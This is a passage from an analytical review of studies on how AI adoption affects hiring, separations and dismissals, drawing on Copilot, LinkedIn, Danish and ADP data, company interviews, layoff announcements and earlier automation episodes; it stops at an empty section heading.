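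Technical hiring at the firms in the study fell by 29% overall between 2022 and 2024. Copilot accounts for about 19% of that fall if only the firms that adopted it because of a review cut their hiring, and for about half if every adopter responded in the same way.

Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Raymond has received a Microsoft Research fellowship. Microsoft could benefit from evidence that Copilot saves labour, though it is unlikely to want headlines about lost jobs for graduates. Other researchers also cannot easily repeat the analysis, because the licence and contract records are internal to GitHub.

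The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions. Today's AI agents can carry out whole programming tasks. The effect on hiring could now be larger, or firms could be taking on more projects because code costs less to produce.

### Junior and senior staff at American firms

Hosseini and Lichtinger studied a much wider range of employers, using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from 281,111 American firms. They had no licence records, so they looked for firms that had advertised for someone to bring generative AI into the firm's work. They searched nearly 200 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT", then used a language model to pick out the ones that were for such jobs. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had posted at least one.

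Junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after the end of 2022. Senior employment had grown faster at adopters than at other firms since 2015 and continued to do so. Within adopting firms, junior employment fell most in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Hosseini and Lichtinger attribute the fall in junior staff at adopters mainly to hiring. They estimate that adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and lost 1.1 fewer, than if they had followed the same trend as other firms. Because fewer juniors left, departures cannot explain the fall.

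The drop of 4.0 junior hires per quarter appears to be closer to 25% of adopters' junior hiring than to the roughly 80% the researchers describe. Their figure compares the drop with the average for all firms, 5.06 junior hires per quarter, but adopters are about five times as large as other firms. Adopters' average hiring and the junior share of their recruits suggest that they took on about 15 juniors per quarter.

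Even that may be too high, because the researchers compared numbers of people rather than percentages. Suppose junior hiring fell by 20% at every firm for reasons unrelated to AI. Adopters would lose three hires a quarter, and other firms, which take on about four juniors, would lose fewer than one. The method would attribute the difference of about two hires to AI. If junior departures fell by 10% everywhere, the method would show about 0.9 fewer departures at adopters, which is most of the reported 1.1. The 9% fall in junior employment avoids this problem because it comes from comparing proportional changes.

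The main objection to the 9% figure is that firms that recruit AI specialists differ from firms that do not. More than half of the adopters are in information or professional services, and technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and then cut back. Hosseini and Lichtinger respond that junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022, and that the result holds when they compare firms within the same industry. They also found that junior employment had not reacted more strongly to earlier interest-rate surprises at adopters than at other firms.

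The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, when fewer than one in ten of them had advertised an AI job. These firms may have used AI before they advertised, cut hiring because they expected automation, or been affected by something else. A separate analysis that measures time from each firm's first AI job advertisement is more convincing about timing. In it, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after two years.

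### Danish workplaces

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no such effect in Denmark. The researchers surveyed workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, office clerks and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. They linked the answers to official records of jobs, pay and hours up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

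Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots with those that did not, before and after November 2022. Encouragement made no detectable difference to total employment, hires, separations, or the number of early-career workers. For pay and hours, they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The limit was 1% in an earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025).

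Strict employment law is probably not the reason, because hiring and dismissing workers costs little in Denmark, much as in the United States. Selection may also be less of a problem than in the American studies. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar employers often had different policies.

A stronger objection is that the two groups of workplaces did not differ very much in how they used AI. Even where employers offered no encouragement, software or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one daily. With encouragement alone, the figures were 76% and 18%. If a workplace where everyone used a chatbot daily needed 10% less labour, and less use had a proportionally smaller effect, raising daily use by 11 percentage points would reduce the need for labour by only about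 1%, which the study could easily miss. At workplaces that also provided software and training, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, so the effect would be about 2%, roughly the smallest the study could detect.

The survey suggests that about 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks in their jobs. Some of these tasks were new, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, detecting homework written with AI. Employers who find other work for their staff have less reason to dismiss anyone, though they may also have less reason to recruit.

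### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the most recent records, which go up to June 2026 and come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. Its main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. The researchers did not know which firms used AI, so they compared occupations by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

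Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if their number had grown as fast as in the other occupations. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew.

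The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Separation rates have fallen since 2022 in both exposed and less exposed occupations, and among young workers they fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in less exposed ones. Lower hiring shrinks this age group faster than it shrinks a firm's total staff, because people leave the group when they turn 26.

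The main objection is that occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in other ways, above all in education. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrinks to 9.1 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level, so a weak market for graduates could explain much of the gap. They reply that AI may be especially good at what people learn from formal education, in which case accounting for education would remove part of AI's effect. They also found a similar gap among jobs that do not require a degree.

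Two other problems make the size of the gap uncertain. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, although the difference had roughly returned to its earlier level by November 2022. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, which overrepresent large firms and exposed jobs.

There is some evidence that AI plays a part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly use it to assist their own work. Employment of young workers fell only in occupations where handing tasks to AI was common. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. Even so, the researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

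### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Comparison | Data end | Hiring | Separations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond and Dillon | Firms with earlier and later contract reviews | June 2025 | 29% lower for technical staff at firms that adopted because of the review | No detectable change |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Firms that did and did not advertise a job introducing AI | March 2025 | 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter | 1.1 fewer juniors a quarter |
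| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed occupations, workers aged 22 to 25 | June 2026 | Fell more in exposed occupations | Fell at least as much in exposed occupations |

Studies disagree partly because some count recruits and others count staff. Raymond and Dillon show this by ignoring the contract reviews and comparing firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did. After November 2022, technical hiring at the buyers fell by about 10% relative to the others, but their technical staff was about 7% larger than before. A researcher could use the first figure to argue that AI destroys jobs or the second to argue that it creates them, but both follow from a hiring boom at the buyers in 2021, which made later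 hiring look low and left the firms with more people.

A different weakness of comparisons between occupations is that they can mix the effects of AI with those of other causes. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot, as American interest rates rose. Raymond and Dillon estimate that at least half of the fall between 2022 and 2024 had causes other than Copilot. Researchers who compared programmers with less exposed workers would attribute the whole fall to AI unless they could remove the effects of the other causes.

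Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also hide a real effect. If every employer hires fewer juniors because it expects automation, those that use AI will look no different from those that do not. Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but that workplaces encouraging chatbots did not account for the decline. Their comparison cannot show whether the cause was expectations that all employers share or something other than AI.

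The studies also measure very different degrees of adoption. A Danish employer can encourage chatbot use without spending anything. Firms that buy Copilot generally license it for most of their technical staff, and firms that recruit someone to introduce AI are planning to change how they work. A firm has more reason to cut hiring when it has reorganised work around AI, so the larger effects in the two American studies of adopters are unsurprising.

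The sizes of the effects explain some of the conflict. In the Copilot study, lower hiring reduced technical staff by an estimated 1.6% in the first year. An effect of that size on total employment would also be hard to detect in the Danish data. The Danish and American results for early-career workers are harder to reconcile, but the Copilot effect is clearest for junior programmers, who belong to only one of the 11 occupations in the Danish data.

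The contract reviews are the strongest evidence because they come closest to random assignment. The Danish study is a good reason not to assume the result holds in every office where people use a chatbot.

### Fewer hires, but no clear fall in dismissals

Regular AI users in the German experiment planned both fewer hires and fewer dismissals. The employment records support the finding on hiring, at least for junior staff whose work AI can largely do. This fits the idea that firms treat hiring as an investment that they stop making when they doubt the job will last.

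The evidence that firms dismiss fewer people after adopting AI is much weaker. Departures of junior staff fell at the adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, which resembles the tax advisers' pattern. But this may just reflect fewer resignations in a weak job market, and firms with fewer junior staff also have fewer who can leave.

None of the four studies separates dismissals from resignations, so a large change in dismissals could go unnoticed. In the United States, dismissals make up a third of separations. If the same was true of the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, and resignations stayed constant, these firms could have more than tripled dismissals or cut them by four-fifths, and the change in total separations would still fall within Raymond and Dillon's confidence interval. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from Hyman and colleagues of more layoffs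 among college-educated Californians in exposed jobs.

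## Company interviews and layoff announcements

Employment records seldom show why someone left a firm or why the firm didn't fill the job. Managers know the reasons, but in 2026 their private and public accounts differed widely. In interviews with Anthropic, most companies said they had slowed hiring and dismissed hardly anyone. Between January and November, American employers publicly announced more than 142,000 job cuts that they attributed to AI.

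### What Anthropic's customers described

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published on 23 November, draws on 66 interviews that Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory conducted at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), the companies ranged from AI start-ups to century-old firms and included manufacturers, law firms, hedge funds and trucking companies.

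*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the companies it covers were hiring less because of AI. Ten were hiring more, mainly to roll out the tools. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reduction in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from companies leaving posts empty after people resigned.

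One company built an AI agent that compares documents with the company's approval rules, and then reduced its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%. At another, executives had begun to get answers from the company's databases through AI, so the company saw no more need for junior analysts.

A start-up estimated that it would need four times as many staff without AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Such estimates can exaggerate the number of jobs that AI has prevented. If the start-up has ten employees, its estimate implies that AI prevented 30 jobs. But without AI, the start-up might have been unable to pay 40 people, and might have served fewer customers or closed.

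Nine companies had cut outsourced work, such as software development, customer service and legal work. Offshore contractors were particularly affected, which the researchers suggest may be an early warning for the international business services industry. The finding of few dismissals applies only to the companies' own American staff.

One reason for the small number of dismissals is that companies mostly used AI to produce more. Huxiu reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased output and 19% cut costs. Some companies gave employees responsibility for a whole process, and others moved people to work that AI couldn't speed up, such as reviewing code or judging how to approach a sale. This resembles Brüll and colleagues' explanation for the plans of regular AI users in Germany. But the published results cover dismissals that AI caused and not those it prevented, so they cannot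 show whether these companies dismissed fewer people than they would have without AI.

Employers also don't learn about some of the time that AI saves. One executive found that employees were reluctant to disclose that they were saving ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A manager who doesn't know about those hours is unlikely to leave a job unfilled because of them.

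### The limits of interviewing customers

Anthropic chose the companies for their variety, and all of them were paying for its product, so the sample probably left out firms that had tried AI and given it up. The two-thirds figure therefore can't be applied to American employers generally. In the New York Fed's regional survey, only about 15% of service firms using AI had reduced hiring because of it. Even if the 58 companies had been a random sample, finding dismissals at two of them would be consistent with a true share anywhere between 0.4% and 12%.

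Like the executives in employer surveys, the interviewees had to guess what would have happened without AI, and customers who like a product may credit it with savings that have other causes. With 66 interviews at 58 companies, Anthropic mostly heard from one person per company, who may not have known about dismissals in other departments. Anonymity should have made people more willing to discuss dismissals, but some may still have hesitated to tell a supplier about them.

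Anthropic has conflicting interests, because it can use evidence that Claude saves labour to sell Claude, but evidence of mass dismissals could provoke a public backlash.

Interviews are better for learning how companies reduce hiring than for measuring how many do so. A survey answer of "hired fewer people" could mean that a firm left a post empty after a resignation, which shrinks the firm, or that it never created the post, which only slows its growth. Some executives also discuss reduced hiring publicly. Neely notes that in October the finance chief of the software company ServiceNow told investors that efficiency gains meant "we're able to not hire as many people".

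### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies pay to help dismissed staff find new work, counts the job cuts that US employers announce each month and records the reasons they give. The table combines the totals in its latest monthly report (Blumenfeld, 2026, in *Challenger Report*) with the AI figures from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news item on the same report. The approximate figures are calculated from the published totals and percentage changes.

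| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI | About 54,800 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other reasons | About 1,116,000 | About 550,000 | −51% |
| AI as a share of the total | About 5% | 21% | |

Employers blamed AI for many more job cuts in 2026 than in 2025, but announced far fewer cuts overall. Government accounted for more than half of the decline, as its announced cuts fell by 92% to 23,794. Announced cuts outside government fell by roughly 23%. Challenger began to track AI as a separate reason in 2023, and two-thirds of the 214,218 AI-related cuts it has recorded since then came in the first 11 months of 2026.

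The job cuts that employers attributed to AI are small compared with ordinary turnover, equal to about 0.7% of the layoffs and discharges that American employers make in 11 months at the 2025 rate.

The monthly figures also swing widely. In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 cuts and attributed 20,992 of them (28%) to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October. Market and economic conditions were still the most common reason, at 33%. A few large announcements must account for most of the jump, since companies' use of AI can't have grown sixteenfold in a month.

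Challenger's AI total for November probably includes cuts at Procter & Gamble, which announced that month that it would use automation to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, up from 2,304 a year earlier. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. If Challenger recorded the whole plan at once and listed AI as the reason, one company's plans for the next four years make up most of November's AI total.

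### From announcement to dismissal

A company can make an announced cut without dismissing anyone. Suppose that 10% of its staff resign or retire each year. If the company replaces nobody, its workforce shrinks by 34% in four years. To shrink by 25% over the same period, in the middle of Procter & Gamble's range, it could replace three of every ten people who leave. Companies can also abandon a plan, extend it or make the cuts more slowly.

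News reports sometimes treat announced layoffs as completed job losses. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), based on an article in The Hill, reported that employers "shed 75,321 jobs" in November. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported the official estimate for that month, a net loss of 6,000 jobs. The two figures are compatible because the official one is net of hiring and many of the announced cuts had not yet taken place.

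### Whether AI is the real reason

Challenger records the reason an employer gives, and employers have some incentive to cite AI. A company looks badly run if it blames falling sales or admits that it hired too many people a few years ago, but blaming AI can make the same cut look like progress. Critics call this "AI washing". Technology companies are an obvious place to look for it because many hired heavily in 2021, and several have cited AI this year. They announced 178,450 cuts between January and November, more than any other industry.

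Investors do not reliably reward companies for announcing layoffs linked to AI. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements that American public companies made over five years. Ma describes the results in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026). On average, share prices barely moved after AI-linked layoff announcements, though shares in the payments company Block rose sharply.

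Naming AI as the reason for a layoff may still help a company's share price. If an ordinary layoff lowers the price by 1% and one linked to AI leaves it unchanged, mentioning AI is worth that 1%. Ma's article does not compare the two kinds of layoff. Executives may also name AI because they expect investors to like it, even if investors turn out to be indifferent.

Other employers may sincerely believe in AI but act before it can do the work, as executives told Davenport and Srinivasan. Ma cites an Atlanta Fed study in which about 90% of executives believed that AI had not yet raised productivity at their companies. If that also holds for the companies announcing cuts, most of those cuts can't be due to work that AI already does. But executives at those companies might be more likely than others to be in the remaining 10%.

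Adjustment costs alone don't explain such early dismissals, but Ma gives two reasons a public company might not wait until the software works. Managers who have spent heavily on AI are under pressure to show a return quickly, and cutting payroll is the fastest way to do it. Some companies also began dismissing people before they invested, to free up money for AI. In that case AI is a real cause of the dismissals, even if no machine can do the work of the people who lose their jobs.

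The four explanations lead to different predictions about what happens after the announcement.

| Why the employer names AI | What should happen afterwards |
|---|---|
| AI already does the work | Output holds up with fewer staff |
| The employer expects AI to do the work | The employer rehires some people if AI disappoints |
| The employer needs money for AI | AI spending rises, and cuts also affect jobs that AI can't do |
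| The employer would have made the cuts anyway | Competitors in the same position make similar cuts without naming AI |

An announcement that identifies the tasks AI has taken over is easier to check than one that mentions only "efficiency". Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast recommend that employers who cite AI say which work it changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

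### How dismissals may affect the use of AI

Ma and colleagues also found that announcements of AI investment and of job cuts caused by AI increased together. They conclude that many companies treat staff reductions as part of their AI strategy. But both kinds of announcement could have become more common after ChatGPT's release even if different companies were making them. The conclusion would be more convincing if companies that invested in AI then cut more jobs than similar companies that did not.

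The researchers then analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and companies whose employees were more negative about AI tended to be less productive. Ma argues that layoffs make the remaining staff fear for their jobs, which turns them against AI and cancels out some of its benefits. Low productivity could also cause the negativity, since employees at a struggling company may dislike AI because they already expect to be dismissed.

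Still, Anthropic's interviews suggest that the mechanism is realistic. Faisal reports that automation imposed from above could make employees feel insecure, and that the experts whose knowledge a company needed to automate a process sometimes resisted. This gives the employer a reason to avoid dismissals, which models of severance and recruitment costs leave out. If a tax firm wants its clerks to explain how they handle unusual receipts so that it can automate the process, it would be unwise to dismiss one of them first. This could help explain why an employer who is serious about AI would plan fewer dismissals, although neither Ma nor Anthropic tested that explanation.

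### Official layoff notices

American employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' written notice of a mass layoff or site closure. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers who file its own version of this notice whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the layoffs.

Employers have less reason to exaggerate the role of AI in layoff notices to a labour department than in statements to investors. They may prefer to understate it, because the notices are public and admitting that AI is replacing workers can anger staff and politicians. The notices are therefore most useful for checking whether a company gave the state and its shareholders the same reason for a layoff. They can't be used to measure AI's whole effect on jobs, because they omit small layoffs, attrition and hires that never took place.

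### How few dismissals can produce a large total

The interviews and the announcements seem to conflict mainly because Anthropic counted companies, while Challenger counts jobs. Suppose 58 companies each have 1,000 employees, and two dismiss 30 people each because of AI. The other 56 would report no such dismissals, but the group would still have lost 60 of its 58,000 jobs, or about 0.1%. The cuts that American employers attributed to AI between January and November also equal about 0.1% of the country's 135 million private-sector jobs. Two companies in 58 is about 3%, close to the 4% of AI-using service firms that reported such dismissals to the New York Fed in 2026.

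Suppose that 39 of the 58 companies each hire 15 fewer people because of AI and ten each hire 15 more. The group would make 435 fewer hires, about seven times the number of dismissals, and none of the companies would have to announce anything. These numbers are invented, but Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study did find less hiring with no detectable change in separations.

Ronnie Walker, an economist at Goldman Sachs, analysed what nearly all S&P 500 companies told investors about the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that companies that discussed AI in connection with their workforce had cut job openings more sharply than others that year. They attributed only a minority of the layoffs they discussed to AI, though that share was growing.

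Dismissals on this scale would probably not show up in national unemployment figures. In an earlier study of American survey data, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI, and estimated that it could detect a rise of about one percentage point relative to unexposed workers. Even if every job cut that employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026 had fallen on this group, and nobody had found another job, its unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.4 points. The study did find a sign of weaker hiring among young workers. After ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations was about 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed occupations, though this result was barely statistically significant. The study found no such fall among workers over 25.

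## Why job losses can come later than adoption

Most employers that use AI have not dismissed anyone because of it, although many expect to need fewer people. Buying software may be quicker than shrinking a workforce. A firm may have to reorganise its work first, or it may keep people because they are hard to replace, expensive to dismiss, or required by law or by clients. Some of these reasons would only delay job losses, while others could prevent them permanently.

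### Reorganising work before saving labour

If 80 employees each save half an hour a week, their firm saves 40 hours a week, the equivalent of one full-time job. But the savings are spread across 80 jobs, so none of them has become unnecessary. To employ one person fewer, the firm has to reassign tasks, decide who checks the AI's output and retrain some employees. In the meantime, staff spend part of the saved time learning and experimenting. Measured productivity therefore stagnates or even dips before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Computers followed a similar path in the United States. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up only in the 1990s.

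Baslandze and colleagues looked for such a lag in their survey of American financial executives, published in May 2026. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker, and also calculated the change from the executives' other answers:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI.

The table shows both measures. The direct estimates come from the March version of the paper by Baslandze and colleagues, which included a few more respondents.

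| AI's effect on productivity | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executives' direct estimate | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The implied gain for 2026 matches the gain that executives thought they had made in 2025, and the two are also close in each of four broad sectors. That would fit a lag of about a year between working faster and earning more. But the 2026 figure is a forecast, and executives who overestimate AI would also report gains that never appear in their firms' accounts. If AI turns out to have added no more to revenue growth in 2026 than in 2025, overestimation will look more likely than a lag.

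Even once productivity rises, job losses may be small. When firms are weighted to represent the whole economy, the forecasts for 2026 imply a productivity gain of 1.9% and a fall in employment of less than 0.4%. Roughly four-fifths of the expected gain therefore comes from higher revenue and a fifth from fewer staff.

Job cuts may still take longer to appear than extra sales. Among firms that had invested in AI, those that considered new or better products a very important reason for investing expected an implied gain 1.2 percentage points larger in 2026. For firms that wanted to reduce labour costs, the difference was 0.4 points and could be due to chance. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that saving labour requires deeper changes to how a firm works, so the benefits arrive more slowly. The same result would appear if AI were not yet very good at saving labour.

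Telephone switching is an extreme example of slow reorganisation. Operators, who connected calls by plugging cables into a switchboard, once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin replacing its operators until the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to how closely the operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. AT&T had to adapt the business and the machines to each other, and even then the machines paid off only in larger markets.

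*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that preparing a single telephone exchange for dial service took two to three years. The telephone company had to obtain regulatory approval, install equipment, hand out dial telephones and print directories with new numbers. The changeover itself took a few minutes. About 32% of the company's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last exchange did not switch until 1978.

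AT&T reorganised before it adopted the technology, whereas a firm today can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon and reorganise later. Job losses may therefore seem slow to follow AI partly because researchers measure the delay from the date of subscription.

If job losses are delayed because firms must first reorganise, firms that have already rebuilt their work around AI should employ fewer people than similar firms that have not. The American and British surveys are consistent with this, though they show only correlations: firms with AI in more of their business, or with tools built for them, were more likely to report cuts. The Copilot study suggests that the delay can be short for well-defined tasks, because hiring of programmers fell within a year.

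### When staff are hard to replace

Brüll and colleagues report that in 2023 Germany had 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk and two for every unemployed tax adviser. Most of the clerk posts would have stayed empty even if every unemployed clerk had filled one.

When workers are scarce, AI can save a lot of labour before anyone loses a job. Suppose a practice has enough work for ten people but has found only nine. If AI cuts the work by 10%, the vacancy disappears and all nine stay. A further cut would leave the practice with someone it doesn't need, but it might keep that person in case a colleague resigns. Employment would then stay the same, though vacancies would fall.

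Unemployment in Germany has risen since 2023, so clerks may have become easier to find. But the ratio of vacancies to unemployed clerks would have to fall a lot for the shortage to end. If vacancies fell by a third and the number of unemployed clerks doubled, there would still be about 1.2 vacancies for each unemployed clerk.

The tax advisers' own answers are only partly consistent with a staff shortage. They expected wages to rise quickly, as is typical when staff are scarce, but very few advertised a job in the following months. Perhaps most practices recruit through contacts or have stopped advertising jobs that nobody applies for.

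The Copilot study suggests that firms in the United States wanted fewer new programmers, yet separations did not clearly rise. Something other than a shortage of applicants must therefore have led firms to keep their existing programmers.

Comparing regions within Germany would be a better test. If practices keep their clerks because replacements are hard to find, those that use AI should start dismissing clerks first in the regions where replacements are easiest to find.

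### What it costs to dismiss someone in Germany

Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act (*Kündigungsschutzgesetz*) covers employees who have been with their employer for more than six months. To dismiss them, the employer needs a reason based on their conduct, their personal circumstances (such as long illness), or urgent operational requirements. Automation can count as an operational requirement, but the employer must show that the job no longer exists and that the company has no other suitable vacancy. The dismissal is unlawful if the employee could fill another post after reasonable retraining.

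When several clerks do comparable work, the employer also has to consider their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability, so it can't simply dismiss the least productive one. A dismissed employee has three weeks to sue, and many cases end in a payment. When an employer offers compensation in return for not being sued, one statutory formula is half a month's pay per year of service. Under that formula, a clerk with 12 years' service and a salary of €3,500 a month would receive €21,000. Dismissal costs widen the inaction range because they give the firm good reason to wait for a resignation.

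These rules apply only in establishments with more than ten employees, with an exception for some people hired before 2004. The median firm in the tax-adviser survey had nine, so more than half of the firms are probably exempt. Apprentices don't count towards the total, someone who works up to 20 hours a week counts as half an employee, and someone who works up to 30 hours counts as three-quarters. A practice with 14 staff, six full-time and eight on 20 hours a week, therefore counts as having ten employees and is exempt.

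Exempt employers must still observe special protections, such as those for pregnant employees, and notice periods, which rise from four weeks to four months after ten years' service and seven months after 20. But they need no operational reason to dismiss someone and face a much smaller risk of a lawsuit. Dismissal law is therefore unlikely to be the main reason a typical respondent would keep a clerk whose work a machine could do.

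The law could still protect most of the industry's workers, because larger practices employ more of them. Of five practices with 3, 5, 9, 20 and 60 full-time staff, only the two largest are above the threshold, but they employ 80 of the 97 people.

If the law delays job losses, practices just above the threshold, with 11 or 12 employees, should dismiss fewer people after adopting AI than practices with nine or ten. Brüll and colleagues approximate this comparison by splitting their sample at the median firm size, which is just below the threshold. They found that the automation figures had broadly similar effects on both halves. This is only weak evidence that the law matters little, because the estimates are imprecise and concern plans in a hypothetical situation.

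Evidence from Denmark also suggests that dismissal costs are not the only reason job losses can come later than adoption. Danish employers can dismiss people cheaply, yet workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no more separations than those that did not.

### Licences and clients

In Germany, much of the tax work done for others is legally reserved for licensed advisers. Brüll and colleagues give the example of filings for limited liability companies. They also point to TurboTax, a program for preparing tax returns, in the United States. The economist Austan Goolsbee found in 2004 that such software had displaced some routine work, especially among affluent and educated households, but that people with complicated tax affairs still went to a professional.

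Licensing protects advisers much better than it protects clerks. The law requires a qualified person to take responsibility for the work, but that person could check a machine's drafts instead of a clerk's. A practice with two advisers and seven clerks could in principle keep the advisers and dismiss most of the clerks without breaking any licensing rule. Licensing would protect clerks better if it limited how many automated drafts an adviser could sign.

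Clients can protect clerks' jobs more directly, because many clients want to deal with a person. The fee schedule strengthens this preference, because clients often pay the same whether or not they accept a machine. But the preference applies only to the work that clients see. A client who wants to hear a familiar voice on the telephone may not care whether a person or a machine recorded the invoices.

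For advisers' own work, the technology's limits may matter as much as the licence. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues found AI less helpful for tasks that require high-stakes judgement of a particular case, such as tax strategy.

Unlike the delay from reorganisation, the protection that licences and client preferences give some jobs has no predictable end. It could last for decades, or until parliament changes the law or clients change their minds. In Germany, independent bookkeepers can post a client's transactions and run payroll without an adviser's licence. If they cut staff as slowly as tax practices do, licensing is probably not what protects the clerks' jobs.

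### Robots in German factories

Earlier waves of automation show who loses out when a firm needs fewer people, and how long that takes. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) studied industrial robots in 402 German districts between 1994 and 2014. They predicted each district's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, and used robot adoption in other European countries to separate the effects of advances in robotics from those of changes in German demand.

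The researchers found no effect on total employment. Each additional robot was associated with roughly two fewer manufacturing jobs and two more jobs elsewhere, mainly in services that firms buy from other firms. However, neither change is statistically significant at the 5% level under their more cautious method of calculating standard errors.

Manufacturing employment fell by 0.47% for each additional robot per 1,000 workers, mostly because young people started fewer careers in manufacturing. People who entered the labour market after 1994 account for 0.25 points of the fall, and existing manufacturing workers for only 0.08. More existing workers stayed at their original plant (+0.17), which offset most of the fall in the number who found work at another plant (−0.25). The increase in staying is statistically significant even under the cautious method.

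About three-quarters of the increase in workers staying at their plant came from people who moved to a different occupation there, typically a better-paid one with less routine work. Workers who had to leave their plant lost earnings, so it mattered a great deal whether their employer found them a new role. Young people in districts with more robots were more likely to go to university and less likely to take an apprenticeship, and Dauth and colleagues think they may even have gained in the long run.

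The increase in workers staying with their employers was twice as large in districts with strong unions, and manufacturing lost fewer jobs there. These districts may differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that employers kept some people because dismissing them was difficult, not only because they were useful.

The study compares 1994 with 2014, so it cannot show whether the jobs disappeared early or late in those 20 years.

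### Automating firms in the Netherlands

*What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) uses Dutch records from 2000 to 2016 of what firms paid outside specialists for automation, from warehouse systems to automated customer service. This spending comes in bursts. The 2020 version of the study, by Bessen and colleagues, defines a burst as automation spending that is at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs, and 29% of the 35,567 firms had at least one.

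After such a burst, employees who had been at the firm for at least three years became more likely to leave. Over five years they lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings, or €3,600 for someone who had earned €40,000. The loss came from more days out of work, not from lower daily pay. Unemployment and other benefits covered only part of it, and some older workers retired early.

These losses built up slowly. *Automatic Reaction*, an earlier version of the study, reports that automation displaced far fewer people than mass layoffs do, and that its effects were more gradual. A researcher who looked only at the first few months might have seen very little job loss.

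Losses were larger in smaller firms, which have fewer other posts to offer. Close relationships at work may therefore not protect clerks in tax practices. The researchers did not study young people looking for a first job, so they cannot say whether newcomers lost more or less than existing staff.

Ordinary investment in computers caused no such losses. Whether AI will cause them probably depends on how a firm uses it. A chatbot that helps a clerk write letters is closer to a new computer, while an agent that handles bookkeeping from start to finish is closer to an automated warehouse.

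*Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that automating firms grew faster than others overall, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated. Simply comparing the two groups of firms would not reveal this slowdown.

### Telephone operators

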